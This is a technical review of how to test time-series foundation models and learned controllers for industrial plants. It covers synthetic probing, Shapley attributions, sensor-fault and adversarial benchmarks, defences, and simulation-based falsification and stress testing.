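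The researchers tested Chronos-2 and TimesFM-2.5, the predecessor of TimesFM-3, on artificial series. They wrote a small program that generated a series with one adjustable property, such as the wavelength of a sine wave, and added random noise. They then changed the property while keeping the noise identical, so any change in the forecast must come from the property. They measured that property in both the input and the forecast and plotted one against the other. Each series had 200 steps, the forecast covered the next 200, and they repeated every setting with 50 different noise sequences.

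Both models reproduced the wavelength at every setting. Chronos-2 also correctly continued a slow upward or downward drift, while TimesFM-2.5 tended to underestimate it. Both had trouble with a line that reverses direction at regular intervals. TimesFM-2.5 began to fail when the reversals were 25 steps apart, even though the input contained seven of them. Chronos-2 began to fail at 50 steps, with three reversals in the input. Jander and colleagues say they cannot tell whether the long interval or the small number of examples caused the failures.

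Another of their patterns resembles a tank that fills steadily and empties when it reaches a limit. Chronos-2 followed it fairly well, but TimesFM-2.5 smoothed it away when the limit was high. This result is hard to interpret because, at the filling rate given in the paper, a series takes about 208 steps to reach a limit of 50. A 200-step input would therefore end before the tank first emptied, and no model could infer the limit from it.

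The paper's main finding, that both models overestimate how persistent a series is, seems to rest on a mistake. Suppose each value is 0.6 times the previous one plus noise, and the last value is 2. The best single forecasts for the next three values are 1.2, 0.72 and 0.43, which lie on a smooth curve that flattens out at zero. Jander and colleagues compared the persistence of such a curve with that of the noisy input. By this measure any good forecast looks too persistent, because it leaves out the noise, which nobody can predict. They advise against using either model on such series, but a fairer test would check whether the forecast quantiles are the right distance apart.

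The method is still useful, and an operator can apply it to a known process. For example, the operator of a pressure vessel could simulate one that vents at 8 bar, change the venting point to 7 or 9 bar, and check whether the forecast changes to match. The input must show the property being tested clearly enough for a competent engineer to recognise it.

### Shapley values

Hertel and colleagues use Shapley values to calculate how much each input contributed to an individual forecast. Shapley values come from game theory, where they are used to divide a joint payoff among players. An input's Shapley value is the change in the forecast when that input is added to the ones before it, averaged over every possible order of adding the inputs.

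Suppose the forecast is 10 GW with no inputs, 11 GW with past load only, 10.4 GW with temperature only and 12 GW with both. Past load adds 1 GW if it comes first and 1.6 GW if it comes second, so its value is the average, 1.3 GW. Temperature adds 0.4 GW if it comes first and 1 GW if it comes second, so its value is 0.7 GW. The two values sum to 2 GW, the full difference between the forecast with both inputs and the forecast with none.

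Most models cannot run with inputs missing, so programs usually fill the gaps with many random samples. Chronos-2 accepts a shorter context, missing values and fewer covariates, which allows an exact calculation. Hertel and colleagues divided the past load into four periods and added three covariates. These seven inputs have 128 combinations, and Chronos-2 ran them all for one forecast in about five seconds.

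The results agreed with what engineers would expect. On cold days, a further drop in temperature raised the forecast load. Less sunshine also raised it, because rooftop panels then supply less of the demand. A holiday lowered the forecast, and the end of a holiday raised it. The forecast for 7 January was too low because of the previous day's low load, which suggests what to fix.

However, the size of an input's Shapley value is a poor guide to how much that input matters for accuracy. The three covariates accounted for only 11% of the total attribution in Chronos-2, but removing them raised its average error by 37%. They matter on the few days when the weather or the calendar changes and past load is misleading.

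An attribution describes the forecasts that a model has already made. Suppose two models both add 50 MW to the forecast for every degree above 25 °C, but above 35 °C the first continues to add 50 MW per degree and the second adds nothing more. On every day up to 35 °C, they make the same forecasts and have the same Shapley values. On a day of 42 °C, their forecasts differ by 350 MW. The Shapley values from the cooler days cannot reveal this, because the calculation compares forecasts with and without the temperature, not forecasts at different temperatures. The operator has to run both models with the temperature set to 42 °C. That shows what each model will forecast, but if the region has never been that hot, the operator has no data to determine which model is right.

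## Red-teaming the inputs: sensor faults and deliberate manipulation

The evaluations so far assumed that the model received correct inputs. In service, a temperature sensor can get stuck on one reading, a data link can lose half a day of readings, and somebody with access to the network can alter the numbers before they reach the model. A forecasting model returns quantiles for these inputs just as it does for correct ones, so the operator has to find out beforehand how wrong those quantiles will be.

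*Red-teaming* is a search for inputs or situations that make a system behave unacceptably. Testers of numerical models mostly use two methods. In *fault injection*, they add realistic failures, such as a stuck sensor, to recorded data. In *adversarial testing*, they search for the change that does the most damage within stated limits, even if no ordinary fault would produce it.

### Choosing between fault injection and adversarial testing

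Suppose a forecaster predicts the load as the average of the last 100 readings. If each reading has an independent random error of about 1 MW, the errors mostly cancel and the forecast moves by about 0.1 MW. If somebody raises every reading by 1 MW, the forecast moves by 1 MW. A model can therefore pass any number of tests with random noise and still be easy to manipulate. A badly calibrated meter that reads 1 MW too high has the same effect as the manipulation, so random noise is also a poor way to simulate many real faults.

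Every plant has faults, so fault injection is always worth doing. The operator can use the maintenance log to choose which faults to inject and to estimate their yearly cost from how often they occur. Adversarial testing is worth adding if somebody could alter the data and would gain from it, or if the operator wants to know the worst that ordinary noise could do.

Adversarial testing can prove that a model has a weakness, but it does not measure how often that weakness would cause failures in use. The results also depend heavily on the limits the tester sets on changes to the input. Because the usual search methods can miss damaging changes, a search that finds none is only moderate evidence that the model has no weakness.

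### Writing a threat model that fits the plant

A *threat model* is a statement of what an attacker wants, can change and knows. *Are Time-Series Foundation Models Deployment-Ready?* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) sets out threat models for a forecaster. The attacker may want to cause any large error or produce a particular false forecast. They can change only a limited share of the readings, each by a limited amount. An attacker with full access knows the model's weights, while one with query access can only submit inputs and see the forecasts. The table applies this to a substation's load forecaster and includes equipment failure for comparison.

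| | Failing equipment | A dishonest customer | An intruder on the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | None | A forecast that is wrong in a profitable direction | Disruption |
| What can change | The sensors that share the failed part | The customer's own meter readings | Possibly every reading |
| Knowledge | None | Public information | Possibly the model, the data and the alarm limits |

The middle row usually matters most. A test in which every reading can change represents only the intruder. If the intruder can also alter commands to the equipment directly, the forecaster is probably not the part of the plant that most needs protecting. Equipment failures can also affect more sensors than people expect. *Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting* (Windmann, Wittenberg and colleagues, 2026) cites a buoy on which a low battery affected every temperature sensor at once.

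The operator also has to limit the size of the changes. *Adversarial Robustness of Deep State Space Models for Forecasting* (Anand and Pappas, 2026) suggests allowing the attacker any change that does not make an alarm go off more often than usual, instead of setting a fixed limit in megawatts. This ties the threat model to equipment the plant has, although detecting tampering is a task for monitoring. It also makes explicit that a more sensitive alarm leaves the attacker less room but gives more false alarms.

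Keeping the model secret offers little protection. Amazon has published Chronos-2's weights, so an operator who uses them unchanged should assume that an attacker has them too. Anand and Pappas also tested attacks that used only data, with no access to the forecaster, on smaller models trained on each dataset. On a dataset of daily births in the United States, these attacks raised the average error to 922, compared with 380 for an attack with full access to the model. The full-access attack was run with particular settings and was not the strongest possible, so the comparison somewhat understates what an attacker with full access could do.

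### TS-Fault

*TS-Fault* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared 21 forecasting models on six datasets covering energy, electricity load and weather. It used four kinds of fault at five levels of severity, with 20 pairs of histories for each combination. Every model forecast the same period from both the clean history and the faulted one, so any difference in error comes from the fault. The study placed each fault in a part of the history that forecasts depend on heavily, which makes the test harsher than random placement would.

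- **Displaced shock.** A spike, burst or brief shift appears in a series, and its timing is distorted.
- **Broken links.** Several related series seem to react to one event, but with the wrong delay, strength or direction.
- **Change of regime with gaps.** The trend, cycle and variability of a series change, and readings go missing around the change.
- **Cascade.** A faulty sensor upstream disturbs other series downstream, which then lose readings as well.

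Zhao and colleagues call shocks and broken links "observation-level" faults because only the readings are wrong. They call changes of regime and cascades "mechanism-level" faults because the process behind the readings changes too.

On clean data, TimesFM had the second-lowest squared error of the 21 models, at 0.516. With faults, its error was on average 555 times as large, the worst ratio in the study, followed by Chronos (513) and Moirai (366). Since these errors are squared, a ratio of 555 means forecasts missed by roughly 24 times as much. The table gives the median increase in squared error for the three foundation models, for a naive forecast that repeats the last reading, and for an LSTM, an older type of recurrent network.

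| Fault | TimesFM | Chronos | Moirai | Last reading repeated | LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Displaced shock | 8% | 3% | 2% | 0% | 0% |
| Broken links | 1% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Change of regime with gaps | 87,200% | 69,000% | 45,800% | 27,400% | 9% |
| Cascade | 10,200% | 5,800% | 4,900% | 2,100% | 8% |

The foundation models were robust to observation-level faults, with performance falling by at most 8%. The error grew at least tenfold in 884 combinations of model and test condition, all of which involved a change of regime or a cascade.

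The good result for broken links may not hold for newer models. *Attack Detection using Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) notes that the TimesFM version it used forecasts each channel separately. A false relationship between two series therefore cannot distort its forecasts, but it could distort those of Chronos-2 and TimesFM-3, which combine related series.

### What the collapse measures

Zhao and colleagues conclude that foundation models are accurate but fragile. They suggest that these models rely on patterns learned in pretraining, such as regular cycles, and cannot recover when a fault rewrites those patterns. But the naive forecast repeats the last reading and uses no learned patterns, and its squared error still grew about 275-fold under a change of regime. The fault had therefore typically moved the last reading about 17 times as far from the future values as usual.

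The scoring explains much of this. TS-Fault compares every forecast with what happened next in the original, unfaulted record. Zhao and colleagues' example of a regime change is a grid entering emergency operation, and in a real emergency the future load would change too. Suppose a substation's load is steady at 100 MW, then falls to 60 MW when the emergency begins. A good forecaster would predict about 60 MW, but the correct answer in TS-Fault would still be 100 MW, so the forecast would be scored as about 40 MW out.

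Scoring against the unfaulted future is right if the change exists only in the data. For example, a technician may replace a meter with one that reads in different units, so the recorded load drops while the real load stays the same. A model given only this series cannot distinguish the new meter from a real fall in load. The operator needs other evidence, such as a second meter or the maintenance log, to tell which happened.

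Windmann and colleagues faced the same problem in designing their benchmark and left out process changes and cascades where scoring would require a simulated future. Jander and colleagues make the related, more general point that robustness tests that corrupt a model's inputs do not reveal its biases when the underlying process changes. They add that "distribution shift" is hard to define for a foundation model, because its training data are so varied that it is unclear what counts as a shift away from them.

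The scoring also affects the study's other main finding, that models that were more accurate on clean data tended to be less robust (rank correlation −0.54). A model that follows recent readings closely usually forecasts better on clean data, but under this scoring it does worse when those readings have moved. A model that ignored its input would have a perfect robustness ratio of 1. The LSTM's ratio was 1.07, but its clean error was 42% higher than TimesFM's. TS-Fault gives no good reason to replace TimesFM with an LSTM, because nobody scored either model against a future in which the change was real.

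Part of the result holds despite this criticism. All three foundation models did clearly worse than the naive forecast under a change of regime, so they did more than accept the new level. They may have continued the new trend, which would take the forecast even further from the old level. They also returned forecasts from histories that no engineer would have accepted. The operator should put a simple range check in front of the model, which would easily catch a reading 17 times as far from the usual range as normal.

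Which model looks most fragile also depends on how the results are averaged. A few extreme cases dominate TimesFM's ratio of 555. By median increase over all test conditions, TimesFM ranked 18th of 21, and iTransformer, a model trained separately on each dataset, ranked last. Zhao and colleagues constructed their faults from descriptions of documented failures instead of taking them from incident logs, and they leave field validation to future work.

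### Common sensor faults and Chronos-2

Windmann and colleagues' benchmark is closer to what most operators need, and it covers the current Chronos-2. They tested seven forecasters on data from Beijing air quality, a Scottish wind turbine, an electricity transformer and Californian road traffic. They injected eight faults one at a time: drift, weakened signal, noise, spikes, two kinds of timing error, stuck sensors and missing data. The faults don't change the physical process, so the recorded future is still the right answer.

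On the transformer data, which TS-Fault also uses, Chronos-2's squared error under its worst fault was 1.45 times its clean error, whereas the original Chronos had a ratio of 371 in TS-Fault. Most of this gap comes from differences between the tests rather than the models. A baseline with no learned model, which just repeats the last daily or seasonal pattern, had a ratio of 1.29 in the Chronos-2 test and 231 in TS-Fault.

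| Forecaster (transformer data) | Clean error | Error under worst fault | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| DLinear, a simple linear model | 0.438 | 0.548 | 1.25 |
| PatchTST, a transformer trained on these data | 0.431 | 0.566 | 1.31 |
| GRU, a small recurrent network | 0.664 | 0.707 | 1.06 |
| Chronos-2, zero-shot | 0.496 | 0.718 | 1.45 |
| Yesterday's values repeated | 0.634 | 0.817 | 1.29 |

The GRU has the best ratio, but DLinear has the lowest error during a fault, which matters more to an operator. Chronos-2's ratio was also the highest of the seven on road traffic, at 1.91. Its ratio was among the lowest on the air-quality and turbine data, but its clean error there was no better than repeating the last value would give.

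The benchmark put Chronos-2 at a disadvantage in two ways. Each model received only 96 hours of history, and Chronos-2 forecasts much better from longer contexts. Windmann and colleagues also filled each gap with the last valid reading, so Chronos-2 could not use its missing-value flags.

The ratios also vary with the task. When the team forecast only the transformer's oil temperature, six hours ahead, Chronos-2's squared error was six times as large under its worst fault as with good readings, and the other models' errors grew by similar factors. Oil temperature changes slowly and is easy to forecast from good readings, so the error without a fault is small and any ratio looks alarming. The operator should therefore compare the error in degrees or megawatts with the limit in the requirement.

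Windmann and colleagues chose the severities to be comparable across datasets and did not estimate how often faults occur. They say their scores cannot certify safety. An operator can replace the standard severities with faults from the plant's own records, and should include combinations of faults, such as a dead battery that cuts off half the sensors while the rest drift.

### Missing readings and wrong readings

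Chronos-2 seems to tolerate missing readings much better than wrong ones. *$t_0$* (2026), which introduces a competing model, describes a test on 12 forecasting tasks in which the researchers removed readings at random and told each model which were missing. With 75% of the context removed, error (CRPS) rose to 1.27 times its normal level for Chronos-2, 1.50 times for TiRex (another foundation model) and 1.56 times for the version of t0 tested. The effect varied by task, and Chronos-2's error grew 4.4-fold on a series of Covid deaths, where little history remained.

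*EIDOS* (2026), which also introduces a competitor to Chronos-2, reports how Chronos-2 performs on the GIFT-Eval benchmark when readings are wrong rather than missing. Strong random noise raised its CRPS from 0.48 to 0.72. Random bursts of spikes, at the highest rate tested, raised it to 0.99, about twice the clean level. So spikes in part of the history did more harm than losing three quarters of it, although the two studies used different sets of tasks.

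An operator who can recognise a bad reading should mark it as missing before it reaches the model. Many data systems instead repeat the last good value without flagging it. The model could handle a missing reading, but it cannot detect the repeated values, which look like output from a stuck sensor.

### Deliberate manipulation of foundation models

Zhang and colleagues (May 2025, revised December 2025) tested six foundation models on eight datasets from energy, transport, weather, healthcare, sales and computing. The table shows how much error manipulation added, as a multiple of each model's error on clean data, so a value of 1 means the error doubled. Each range runs from the least to the most affected dataset.

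| Model | With full access | With query access |
|---|---|---|
| TimesFM | 15 to 49 | 1.0 to 4.0 |
| Moirai | 0.3 to 1.6 | 0.1 to 0.7 |
| UniTS | 0.1 to 1.5 | 0 to 0.2 |
| Time-MoE | 0 to 0.8 | 0.4 to 1.6 |
| TabPFN-TS | not tested | 0.5 to 2.5 |
| Chronos | not tested | 0.1 to 1.1 |

TimesFM is the obvious outlier. UniTS held up best overall. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to its pretraining on several kinds of task at once, but they did not test that explanation separately.

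Time-MoE's results show how such a test can mislead. On all eight datasets, the attack with full access did less damage than the attack with query access. An attacker with full access can do everything that one with query access can, so the most damage possible with full access must be at least as great. Zhang and colleagues suggest that Time-MoE disrupts the gradients the full-access attack relies on, because it sends each input through only some of its parts. The low figures therefore show that this attack works badly on Time-MoE, not that the model is hard to manipulate. The same caution applies to Chronos and TabPFN-TS, which the researchers could not test with this attack because both models sort values into discrete bins.

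TimesFM's errors are also less worrying than their size suggests. On the electricity data, its normal error was 27% of the average load. An increase of 27 times that amount brings the error to more than seven times the average load, and any check on what the connected equipment can draw would reject such a forecast. A forecast that is 20% too low would do more harm, because staff might believe it.

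Zhang and colleagues' tests, which tried to produce a chosen false forecast, are therefore more relevant to most plants. With full access, they moved TimesFM's forecast 58% to 80% of the way towards a false one that was a scaled, reversed or drifting version of the original. When the false forecast differed from the original for only part of the period, they moved it 27% to 47% of the way. Attempts to change part of the forecast usually failed on Time-MoE, UniTS and Chronos, whose output moved further from the false forecast.

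### How small the changes were

Zhang and colleagues say that even "minimal perturbations" can have large effects, but their main scores do not isolate the effect of small changes. Each score averages 16 combinations of limits on the attacker, who could change between a quarter and all of the readings. A quarter of the combinations therefore allowed the attacker to change the entire history, which is far more freedom than a dishonest customer with one meter has.

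The limit on the size of each change is hard to interpret because the paper defines it as a multiple of the input's variance, so its real size depends on the unit of measurement. A load with a standard deviation of 10 MW has a variance of 100, but the same load in kilowatts has a variance of 100 million, which would allow changes a thousand times as large in real terms. If "variance" here means the standard deviation, the loosest limit still let each reading move by as much as the series typically varies.

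When the attacker could change half of the readings, extending the context from 128 to 512 steps raised the error more than sevenfold, even though longer contexts usually improve accuracy on clean data. But the attacker could also change four times as many readings in the longer context, 256 instead of 64. If the threat model fixes the number of readings instead, the effect may well be smaller. An operator should test this case before giving up a long context.

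Larger models were generally easier to manipulate when the attacker had full access, but size made no consistent difference when the attacker could only query the model. TimesFM was an exception, with the 200-million-parameter version more vulnerable than the 500-million-parameter one. Zhang and colleagues think this may be because the larger version forecast poorly to begin with, so it had less accuracy to lose.

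### Older and newer versions

The models that Zhang and colleagues tested are old by the standards of this field. Ansari and colleagues now compare Chronos-2 with TimesFM-2.5, Moirai 2.0, TiRex and Toto, none of which were in that study. The versions of TimesFM are easy to confuse, because the one that Zhang and colleagues attacked has 200 million parameters, and *Forecasting Realized Volatility with Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) lists TimesFM-2.5 at the same size. The attacked version produced single values. According to *Time Series Foundation Models for Process Model Forecasting* (2025), the first TimesFM focused on such forecasts, while version 2.5 can produce quantiles.

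The results for the original Chronos are an even weaker guide to Chronos-2. Sorting values into bins prevented a full-access test of the original, and Chronos-2 does not use bins.

Achar (2026) tested TimesFM-2.5 with full access to the model on four channels of a public electricity dataset, in a master's project titled *Adversarial Robustness in Time-Series Foundation Models*. The attacks corrupted its forecasts so badly that a later repair reduced the squared error by a factor of 96 to 860. This is good evidence that the newer version is still vulnerable to an attacker who has its weights, but four channels are too few to show whether it is more or less vulnerable than the first version.

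### A realistic threat model at CERN

*Adversarial Robustness of Time-Series Classification for Crystal Collimator Alignment* (Fink, Fernandez Adiego et al., 2026) gives a better example of how to choose the limits. CERN's Large Hadron Collider uses bent crystals to steer stray particles into an absorber before they damage the machine. A crystal works only within a narrow range of angles, so an operator rotates it while two detectors measure particle losses. A small neural network classifies each stretch of the two signals by whether the crystal is aligned. The network was trained on only a few hundred scans and is not a foundation model, but it processes signals much as a forecasting model does.

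The team used adversarial search to find out how badly the classifier could fail under ordinary noise, although the threat model included nobody trying to deceive CERN. Falsely detecting alignment would end the scan too early and leave the crystal at a poor angle, while missing it would waste scarce beam time on another scan.

The team based the limits on the physics of the detectors. Electronic noise affects each detector separately, but fluctuations in the beam affect both together, so the simulated disturbance had a separate part of up to 2% of each signal's standard deviation and a shared part of up to 10%. The team chose these figures as a cautious upper limit after analysing noise in normal recordings.

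The software around the network mattered just as much. Before classification, it rescales each window to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, then pads short windows with zeros. Standard testing tools change the numbers after these steps, so they can alter the padding, which no detector can affect, or produce a window whose average isn't 0, which the real software never would.

The classifier was right on 93.9% of 296 clean windows. In a test that ignored the software, it stayed right under attack on only 9.5%. When Fink and colleagues ran the supposed failures through the real software and discarded the impossible ones, the figure rose to 76.7%. A test that modelled the software and the two kinds of noise from the start gave 79.4%. The last two figures are not directly comparable, because the check behind the 76.7% covered the padding and the size limits but not whether the noise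 had its shared part.

Ignoring the software can also make a model look safer than it is. When one testing tool could alter the padding, the classifier withstood 91.9% of attacks after the team discarded the impossible changes. When the same tool could not alter the padding, the classifier withstood 83.8%. The first search had missed possible changes because it mostly tried impossible ones.

Foundation models also rescale each context, so an operator should make test changes to the raw readings and run them through the complete system, including any software that fills gaps or removes outliers.

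Fink and colleagues also checked whether errors would cancel out over time, since operators look at trends rather than single windows. In one recording, a single disturbance within the limits changed a whole run of consecutive windows from "aligned" to a different class. This is only one example, but it shows that averaging neighbouring outputs is not a dependable protection. Searching for failures that build up through a controller's own actions requires simulating the whole loop.

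### Defences, with their gains and costs

The most common defence is adversarial training, in which developers attack the model during training and teach it the correct answer for each manipulated input. At CERN, Fink and colleagues trained the classifier further in this way, and it became more robust at every noise level without losing accuracy on clean data.

| Noise level | Right under attack, before | Right under attack, after |
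|---|---|---|
| None | 93.9% | 94.3% |
| Half the realistic limit | 87.2% | 91.9% |
| The realistic limit | 79.4% | 86.2% |
| Twice the limit | 39.2% | 57.8% |

The slight gain on clean data may have occurred because the original training set was small and the attacked examples added to it. At twice the realistic noise, an attack still succeeded on about two windows in five.

For forecasting models, the gains are smaller and less consistent. Anand and Pappas used adversarial training on a state-space model, a type of network based on the equations of control theory. On road traffic, error under attack fell by 5%, but error on clean inputs rose by 6%. On river flow, error under attack fell by 16% and clean error by 31%, so most of the benefit there came from better forecasting overall. On the births data, the attack they used for this comparison had hardly any effect even before adversarial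 training.

Windmann and colleagues compared seven defences against sensor faults, using forecasters that they trained on each dataset. Adversarial training made the models less sensitive to faults on the air-quality and turbine data but more sensitive on road traffic. Training on simulated faults consistently helped on traffic, but on the air-quality and turbine data it helped in some training runs and hurt in others. For this defence, the team trained the models on seven kinds of fault and tested them on eight others. An operator should also keep the test faults out of training, because a model trained on them will look more robust than it is.

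Averaging several models was the most consistent way to reduce error. It lowered the squared error during the worst fault on all four datasets, by 0.007 to 0.037. The improvements are small, and the operator has to train and run several models to get them.

Rescaling each input window by its own average and spread improved accuracy on clean transformer and traffic data, but it made models more sensitive to faults on every dataset and in every repetition. Foundation models use a similar step, which may partly explain why they follow a faulty history so readily. It cannot be the whole explanation, because UniTS also uses such a step and resisted manipulation fairly well.

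Achar's repair finds the layer through which an attacked input corrupts the forecast, then makes one small edit to that layer's weights. The edit greatly reduced error and left other forecasts almost unchanged, and the same edit also worked against two other classes of attack. These results are striking, but they come from four channels. A harder test would use an attacker who has studied the edited model.

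All of these methods except averaging require access to the model's training or weights, which an operator using a forecaster through a cloud service does not have. That operator can still check ranges, mark bad readings as missing and compare each feed with an independent one.

Further training on the plant's own data opens another route for manipulation. In a *backdoor attack*, an attacker inserts examples into the training data so that the model behaves normally until a certain pattern appears in its input. *The Target Betrays the Trigger* (2026) describes a defence called SafeTime, which found between 99.6% and 99.9% of the inserted data across the settings tested, though the number of false alarms varied more.

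*TimeGuard* (2026) measures how such a defence affects forecast error when nobody has attacked, which is the usual situation. On road-traffic data, the defence raised the average error of three forecasters by 1.8%. The text gives the maximum increase as 3.5%, but the results show 6.5% for one forecaster and a small improvement for another. The added error is reasonable if outsiders can contribute to the training data, but probably not worth accepting if the data come from meters that the operator controls. Neither defence helps with data that a developer used in pretraining, which the operator usually cannot inspect.

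## Searching for failures in simulation

When a model's output changes the process, its next input depends partly on its earlier outputs. Suppose a controller learned from records of a machine that always stayed within a few millimetres of its target position. If the controller corrects slightly too little, so that each deviation grows by 20% per step, a deviation of 1 mm becomes about 24 cm after 30 steps. No single input looks wrong, because each deviation is only a fifth larger than the last. A test on the original records would miss the problem, because the machine never strays far enough in them for the weak correction to matter.

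*Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) distinguishes a learned controller's error on an expert's recorded data from its error when it runs the system itself, which can be exponentially larger. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that this can happen even if the system is stable both on its own and under the expert's control, at least when the learned controller has a simple form. If the system may be unstable, no method that learns only from recordings of the expert can rule out exponential error growth. These are worst-case results, and errors may grow more slowly in a particular system, but a low error on recorded data does not show that they will.

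The operator therefore has to test the model in a loop with a simulator of the plant. The model reads simulated sensors and issues a command, the simulator calculates the new state, and the model reads the sensors again. A forecaster also has to be tested in a loop if software acts on its forecasts.

### How falsification works

Random simulations of the loop are a reasonable start, but they can easily miss rare failures. Falsification is an automated search for a simulated case that breaks a written requirement. It uses the STL satisfaction margin to identify which cases come closest to failure.

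*Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak, 2026) gives an example in which a simulated car with an automatic transmission starts from rest and must not exceed a speed of 120 in the first 20 seconds.

1. The tester supplies the simulator and the requirement. Here the simulator calculates 50 seconds of driving from the throttle and brake positions.
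2. The tester reduces the inputs to a few numbers. This example uses seven throttle positions and three brake positions, evenly spaced in time, and the software interpolates between them.
3. The program simulates one candidate and calculates its margin. With full throttle at the first three points and none afterwards, the car reaches 119.6 within the 20 seconds, a margin of about 0.4. It passes 120 shortly afterwards, when the requirement no longer applies.
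4. A search method proposes another candidate, aiming for a lower margin. Full throttle throughout gives a speed of 120.2 and a margin of about −0.2. This is a *counterexample*, and the search ends. If the search uses up its budget of simulations first, it ends without a result.
5. The tester replays the counterexample on the real system or a more accurate simulator, because an error in the first simulator may have caused the failure.

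Reducing each input to a few numbers limits what the search can find. With three brake points over 50 seconds, no candidate includes a brief tap on the brake. The search can also get stuck, because the margin does not vary smoothly with the inputs and can have several low points.

Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues search for violations with a language model, which reads the signal names, the earlier results and the signal values at the moment that determined the margin. On 14 of 21 benchmark requirements, it needed fewer simulations on average than existing tools, and on six it usually found a violation on the first try. The name "throttle" is a reason to try full throttle early, whereas an ordinary optimiser has only ten unnamed numbers to work with. The method would probably help less on a plant with uninformative signal names. The language model may also have learned something about the benchmarks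 in training, since they are public.

### Searching an approximation of the system

A detailed simulation can be slow, and a trial on equipment is usually slower. Some tools therefore train a faster approximation of the system, called a *surrogate*, and run most of the search on it.

*Data-Driven Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Kundu, Gon and Ray, 2025) compares two kinds of surrogate. The first is a decision tree, which divides the possible inputs into groups by a series of thresholds and predicts a margin for each group. The paper's program runs the simulator on random inputs from the groups that the tree predicts will fail or, if there are none, from the nearest to failing. If this doesn't produce a counterexample, the program retrains the tree with the new results. The second surrogate is a neural network that predicts the system's state. The program attacks the network with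 the kind of adversarial search used on image classifiers, then checks each apparent failure in the original simulator.

They tested both the decision tree and the neural network on 37 requirements for systems that included water tanks, cruise control, an automatic transmission, engine fuel control and the ground-collision avoidance of an F-16. Searches with the decision tree found violations of 33 requirements, and searches with the neural network found violations of 14. The network was at a disadvantage because its method handles only requirements that a system stay out of a certain region, which excluded 13 of the 37. It still found no violation for ten of the remaining 24.

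On the benchmarks from a yearly competition for such tools, the decision-tree method needed an average of 21 to 523 simulations, depending on the requirement. A rival tool, FReaK, usually needed fewer than 20, but found no violation for the F-16 or for one of the fuel-control requirements. The tree also helps engineers because the thresholds leading to a failing group describe a whole region of dangerous inputs. Once the program had found such a region for the F-16, it needed few extra simulations to find more failures. It took 400 simulations to find one counterexample and only 500 to find 50.

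Kötz and colleagues use more information from each run. Their method trains a neural network on the recorded runs to reproduce how the system changes over time, then converts the network into a short formula. An optimiser uses the formula to calculate the input that should lower the margin most. The method then tests this input on the original system. If the requirement still holds, the method adds the new record to the training data and starts again.

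They tested this on a standard computer model in which a neural network holds a magnet at a target height above a coil. The table compares their method with FReaK. It gives two averages for FReaK because the competition has two sets of rules for the inputs.

| Requirement | Successful runs, Kötz and colleagues | Average simulations, Kötz and colleagues | Average simulations, FReaK |
|---|---|---|---|
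| The magnet settles within 3% of the target, plus a small constant | 10 of 10 | 3.0 | 2.0 or 37.2 |
| The same, within 4% | 10 of 10 | 2.4 | 30.9 or 534.0 |
| A detailed pattern in the first three seconds | 6 of 10 | 4.8 | 192.3 or 165.3 |

FReaK succeeded in every run, so for the last requirement it was slower but more dependable. Kötz and colleagues allowed their own method only ten simulations per run, which may explain some of its failures. They also discarded violations that the optimiser found without converging on a solution. This makes the comparison of methods cleaner, but an operator would want to keep those violations.

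Whenever the magnet is off target, the first two requirements give it two seconds to return, after which it must stay on target for one second. The search violated them by changing the target rapidly. If the target jumps more than once a second, no real magnet could stay on it for a full second, so the violation would reflect a flaw in the requirement or the permitted inputs. Before attributing a violation to the model, an operator should check that the input could occur within the operating envelope and that a good controller could have met the requirement.

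None of these three studies replayed a counterexample on physical equipment or tested a foundation model. Falsification needs only a system's inputs and outputs, so it should work on a loop that contains a foundation model. However, Kötz and colleagues' method does not yet handle systems that switch between modes, which excludes many plants with pumps and valves that turn on and off.

### Adaptive stress testing

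A search for the lowest margin often finds failures that hardly matter. In *Adaptive Stress Testing*, Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018) give the example of an oncoming car that swerves into another car's lane at the last moment. No controller could avoid that collision, so the tester learns little from finding it. Their method looks for the *most likely* failure instead.

Suppose a drone crashes after either a single gust that has a one-in-a-million chance of occurring, or three small disturbances in a row that each have a one-in-20 chance. The three disturbances together have a probability of one in 8,000, which makes them 125 times as likely as the gust. Falsification might return the gust because the gust produces the lower margin, while adaptive stress testing should return the small disturbances.

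The method treats the search as a game against the system. At each time step, the search program chooses a disturbance and receives a reward equal to the logarithm of that disturbance's probability. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so the most likely sequence has the highest total reward. A large penalty applies if the run ends without a failure. The program uses reinforcement learning to concentrate on sequences that have started well.

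Lee and colleagues used the method on prototypes of ACAS X, a system that tells pilots how to avoid other aircraft, while the US Federal Aviation Administration was developing it. They looked for near mid-air collisions, which *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) defines as two planes passing within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally. Directly controlling each of the simulator's models of sensors, aircraft and pilots would have been difficult, so the search chose the seeds of the simulator's random number generators, which determine all the random events in a run. They reported the most likely near-collisions to the ACAS X developers.

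A second version runs two systems side by side and looks for cases where the new one fails and the old one does not. Lee and colleagues used it to compare ACAS X with TCAS, the system ACAS X was designed to replace. This version would suit an operator who wants to replace a working controller with a learned one, because it excludes the hopeless cases where both controllers would fail.

Adaptive stress testing depends on a good model of how likely each disturbance is. Lee and colleagues assume that disturbances at different times are independent, which suits sensor noise but not a lasting fault. Suppose a sensor has a 1% chance of reading low in any second. If the simulator draws each second's reading independently, the probability of ten low seconds in a row is 1 in 10²⁰, so the search will skip it. In reality, a sensor that reads low may be stuck, so the true probability may be close to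 1%. The tester has to build such faults into the simulator as states that persist. The total probability of failure may also be higher than the probability of the most likely failure sequence, because many other sequences may lead to the same crash.

### General-purpose learned controllers

Three studies from 2026 measured how well general-purpose learned controllers perform on selected or randomly drawn cases, but none searched for failures.

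In *Generalist AI Control*, Agyei and Sarhadi (2026) trained a single small network to control 25 systems, including an aircraft, an underwater vehicle and a chemical reactor. The training data were 314,630 demonstrations by conventional controllers, each designed for one of the systems. The network receives the last eight sets of measurements, the target values and a tag that identifies the system. It cannot control a system that was not in its training data.

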